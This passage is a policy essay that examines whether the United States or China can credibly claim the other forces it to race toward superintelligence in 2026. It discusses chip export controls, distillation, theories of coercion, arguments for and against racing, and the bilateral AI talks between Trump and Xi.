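Chinese developers are also the American government's main reason for refusing to set a limit. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters," Axios reported.

President Trump has sounded less like someone under pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In September, he called the fear that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax," according to the Associated Press. That month he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). By early November,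 he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Two weeks later, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg.

Bessent's statement is an excuse, because it gives China's conduct as the reason for America's. Most of Trump's remarks undermine it. A government that considers the danger a hoax puts the risk far below the catastrophe threshold, above which it would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, so it would keep building even if China stopped. Trump's November remark about guardrails fits Bessent's claim better, since it suggests he would accept some limits if China were not so close.

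Chinese officials complain about what the United States does to them deliberately, but seldom say that American progress forces them to race. When Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips in November, a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called them economic coercion and an abuse of export controls, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Chinese government has been open for years about wanting to catch up. A 2017 State Council plan aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The plan came two years before ChatGPT's earliest predecessors attracted much attention and well before the toughest American chip controls.

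The two governments therefore make different claims. The United States mostly excuses its own speed, while China mostly accuses a rival of holding it back.

### A leader and a follower

The two countries also differ in computing capacity. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Huawei's site is one of the largest AI data centers in China, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The estimate probably overstates how far behind Chinese companies are in practice, because it compares single sites rather than whole countries and because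 Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad.

The gap between models is much smaller. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best public American ones, though American companies also have stronger unreleased models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures are now old, but they show how quickly a lead in models can shrink even when the leader has far more computing power.

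One explanation for why Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

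If the official is right, Bessent cannot easily claim both that China depends on copying American models and that it would race ahead without them. A follower that learns from the leader's models will slow down when the leader stops releasing better ones, whether or not it has agreed to pause. China could still do its own research, though, and might eventually overtake an America that stopped for years.

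### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

China could want to catch up in AI without trying to build superintelligence as fast as possible. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear to be racing toward superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they do not think China's public statements and behavior clearly suggest that it wants to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Some of these actors probably believe it. Rendall and colleagues suggest that others may be inflating the threat, and much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would benefit from the policies they promote.

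China's chip purchases also suggest that it is preparing for a long competition and does not want to depend on the United States. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they may buy with a license, because they were trying to develop their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that expected superintelligence within a year or two, and wanted it regardless of the consequences, would probably have bought every chip it could get.

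Some evidence points the other way. The chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, said in 2025 that the company was working toward artificial superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder has long described AGI as his goal. In December 2026 Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, rejected American calls to slow down, telling a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back. Public silence doesn't prove much either, as the secret Soviet biological weapons program showed.

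*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* has three authors, two of whom had already argued against racing and so had a view to defend. Its point about technology controls has also become weaker, because China proposed its own export controls on AI in October 2026.

The evidence adequately supports the claim that China will not pause by itself. There is much weaker evidence that China is close to seizing a decisive lead, and Bessent's claim that "nothing else matters" depends on this. American officials may again be reacting to a forecast, as they did during the missile gap. Rendall and colleagues warn that acting on the forecast could make it come true.

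### Pressure applied on purpose

When an American company releases a better model, its Chinese competitors come under pressure whether or not anyone in Washington intended it. Export controls are different because they are meant to leave the other side worse off than it would have been without them.

The US Commerce Department's latest rule, issued on November 16, 2026, requires American licenses for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because the department saw a high risk that chips sent there would end up in China illegally. The rule also restricts chip rentals in data centers abroad by companies with headquarters or parent companies in a group of countries that includes China. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance"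 for some of this access. About 760 H200s would reach that threshold, and the largest data centers have hundreds of thousands of chips.

On Nozick's account, the rule is not "typical economic coercion," as Guo called it, because it contains no conditional threat. Although the United States deliberately made Chinese companies worse off than they were before November, it has not offered China a way to get the chips by doing something else. Schelling distinguished between taking what you want from someone and making him give it to you, and the rule is more like taking. The United States is making China less able to build advanced AI, rather than trying to persuade it of anything.

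Guo would have a better case on other accounts of coercion. The United States is using a large difference in power to restrict what another country can do, which is close to what Anderson means by coercion. Hale would also have called it coercion, since the owner of something scarce is keeping it from people who need it. On a moralized account, however, China would have to show its companies had a right to the chips. Few people think a state must sell technology to a rival that could use it for weapons, although the United States is also restricting what companies in other countries may do with chips they have bought.

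The Chinese response fits Nozick's model more closely than the American rule does. The commerce ministry said that China would take countermeasures if the United States "insist[s] on going its own way," according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). This statement contains both a demand and a penalty for refusing it, though the ministry did not specify the countermeasures. A threat made in self-defense is not necessarily wrong, but a Chinese official who calls the American rule coercion should accept that China's response may also be coercive.

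China's draft controls of October 16 would cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website or an app. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

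These controls would hurt the United States far less than the chip rule hurts China, because American developers do not need Chinese models to stay at the frontier, while Chinese developers badly want American chips. The draft could also be a safety measure, since a government worried about dangerous models might restrict where companies can deploy them. Americans make the same argument for their own controls.

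China can say with some justification that American controls forced it to develop its own chips, since they removed the obvious alternative. DeepSeek says Huawei's chips already handle a substantial share of the traffic for one of its models. But the Chinese government was trying to become self-sufficient in semiconductors before the United States imposed its broad controls in 2022, so the controls strengthened an aim it already had. On Nozick's account, the Americans did not coerce China into making chips, because they would have preferred that China make none.

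The chip rule also weakens the American excuse that the United States cannot slow down because China will not. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed people who say the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips overseas. The United States is therefore slowing China down by force. If the controls work, they should give the United States more time to be careful.

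### Race talk and regulation at home

American politicians who say that China leaves the country no choice are often arguing with other Americans. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to win. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that without it the United States would lose to China. OpenAI wrote to the government that year about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030." Google also described a global competition whose outcome would depend on policy decisions.

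Abiri accepts that countries compete in AI but argues that giving up regulation would not help them. It would help only if a lead in AI lasted, rules slowed companies down a good deal, and the extra speed made the country safer overall. He thinks all three conditions are false. In his view, leads vanish within months, clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and unregulated models could help criminals and hostile governments spread propaganda or make biological weapons.

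The evidence for the second point is the weakest. Abiri compares AI with cars and credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD, but a rule that encourages one kind of innovation is different from a rule that makes a developer wait. The point about short leads can also support either side. If a lead lasts only a few months, a country that pauses may soon lose it, but may also be able to win it back. People who favor racing would reply that superintelligence will be the exception, and evidence about past models cannot disprove this.

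Abiri has a stronger case when he objects to how Americans use the argument. Pressure from China might excuse a refusal to stop training, but not a refusal to let auditors see the results. Competition also does not rule out regulation altogether. Since 2023, China has required companies to register many public AI services and assess their security, and its developers have kept up reasonably well. Someone who opposes a particular rule because of China should be able to estimate how many weeks of delay it would cause.

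### The strongest case for racing

The best argument for racing is that some losses are permanent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but present this argument fairly. AGI could do most or all work, including research, which would give its owner an economic and technological lead and then military superiority. An authoritarian state might use this to dominate the world, abolish free elections and make its control of the population impossible to overthrow. Racing unnecessarily wastes money and creates risks, but a country that loses to such a state may never get another chance.

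Many people who worry about AI accept at least part of this. Dario Amodei, who called for a slower pace in September, warned in the same essay that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and asked for continued restrictions on chip sales, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). His position is consistent, since someone can want everybody to slow down and still care who leads.

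Chinese domination could be permanent, but so could losing control of a superintelligence, so irreversibility alone is not a reason to race. Suppose that pausing would raise the chance of lasting Chinese domination by 5 percentage points, and that racing would raise the chance of human extinction by 2. Racing is then the better choice if domination would be more than two-fifths as bad as extinction. If racing added 10 points to the chance of extinction, domination would have to be more than twice as bad. The choice depends heavily on both changes in probability, and officials who say that nothing matters except winning the race leave out the added risk of extinction.

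In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. A decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to include the ability to prevent it from retaliating. China would then have a strong reason to attack American data centers before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. The United States could avoid this danger only if China did not understand what was at stake, which contradicts the case for racing; if the project stayed secret, which is unlikely for something so large; or if China thought it could win, which means that the United States might lose.

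Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, since otherwise rivals would have time to catch up. But developers are most likely to lose control when abilities grow very fast. Even if developers kept control, whoever directed a system able to defeat a superpower could probably overcome courts and elections at home, so a race to protect democracy might end it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

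Their argument applies only to people who believe in a decisive advantage. Someone who expects AI to bring large but ordinary military benefits can favor staying ahead without falling into the trap, but cannot also claim that a Chinese lead would be catastrophic. The danger of an attack may also be smaller than they suggest. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and that tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could make a war over AI more likely.

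Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about inspections. They expect that inspectors could find a superintelligence project because it would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. These conditions are nearly the opposite of the "dead zone" that Vaynman and Volpe describe. A separate national project was easier to imagine in 2024. By late 2026, the systems that came closest to superintelligence were commercial products from companies that also sold chatbots, which favors Vaynman and Volpe's view.

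A Chinese official could make the same case for racing, with the two countries' roles reversed. Katzke and Futerman quote an earlier essay in which Amodei hoped democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991," a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The Chinese government has good reason to fear that. Americans can answer that a democracy would use such power better than a one-party state, and many people outside both countries would agree. But this is an argument that the United States ought to win, and it does not show that anyone forced the United States to race, since it would be just as strong if China were not racing at all.

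### What a leader must show when it cites a follower

A state that is behind can argue that stopping would keep it behind. A leader has a harder case to make, because it must show that its rival would overtake it, not merely continue. If China is six months behind and keeps its present pace, the United States could pause for three months and still be three months ahead. The pause of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed would fit within a six-month lead.

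Aschenbrenner favored racing but made a similar point in 2024. He wanted a healthy lead partly so that the United States could "cash in" some of it for safety work. A government that takes this view has to say when it will start using its lead for that work, because otherwise a lead of any size becomes a reason to keep racing.

The leader's best reply is that months may become a poor measure of its lead. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, a three-month lead could matter more than a lead of several years does now, and a follower with stolen or distilled models might achieve the same rapid improvement. This is a serious argument against delay in the last stage of a race, but a less convincing reason to reject every delay before then. It also depends on the same rapid progress that makes losing control of AI more likely.

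A leader that believed its own claim that nothing matters more than winning would also be unlikely to sell its rival chips that could help it win. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States repeatedly loosened its chip controls and allowed H200s to go to China under certain conditions, which they take as a sign that it has not consistently been racing.

So Bessent's claim holds only in a weaker form. The United States can fairly say that it should not stop indefinitely on its own, because China would probably continue and might eventually overtake it. But the United States has not shown that China prevents it from pausing briefly or regulating its own companies. China can fairly say that the United States is deliberately holding it back, but not that this forces it to build superintelligence.

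### Talks without an offer to slow down

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After their September meeting in Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence," and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical apart from the name. The channel could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But in mid-November neither side had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

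Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The plan did not commit them to slowing down, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement but reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such a limit is welcome, but it shows little about the race because few generals want AI to start wars without human involvement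 anyway. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

Neither government has publicly said what it would stop building if the other stopped too, so Bessent's prediction that China won't pause is untested. It may well be right, and Gao's speech supports it, but Gao is an adviser and was answering American executives, not an American offer.

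China's official reply to those executives is even weaker evidence. In September Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Amodei had called for a slower pace and for keeping chips from China, which a Chinese official could easily have heard as a proposal to make the American lead permanent. Rejecting that proposal does not show that China would reject fair terms.

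Fair terms are hard to find when one side is so far ahead in computing power. If both countries froze their computing power, China would stay behind indefinitely. If they instead capped the size of a training run at what the largest American site can do now, China could keep adding computing power for years, and the cap would at first restrict mainly the United States. China would have little reason to refuse such a cap except the inspections. The United States would also be giving up enough to make its offer believable.

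The United States could offer to relax part of the chip rule and open some of its own data centers to inspection in return for inspections of Chinese ones. China could make the same proposal first, and would lose very little if Washington refused. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle a tariff truce before it expires on January 10.
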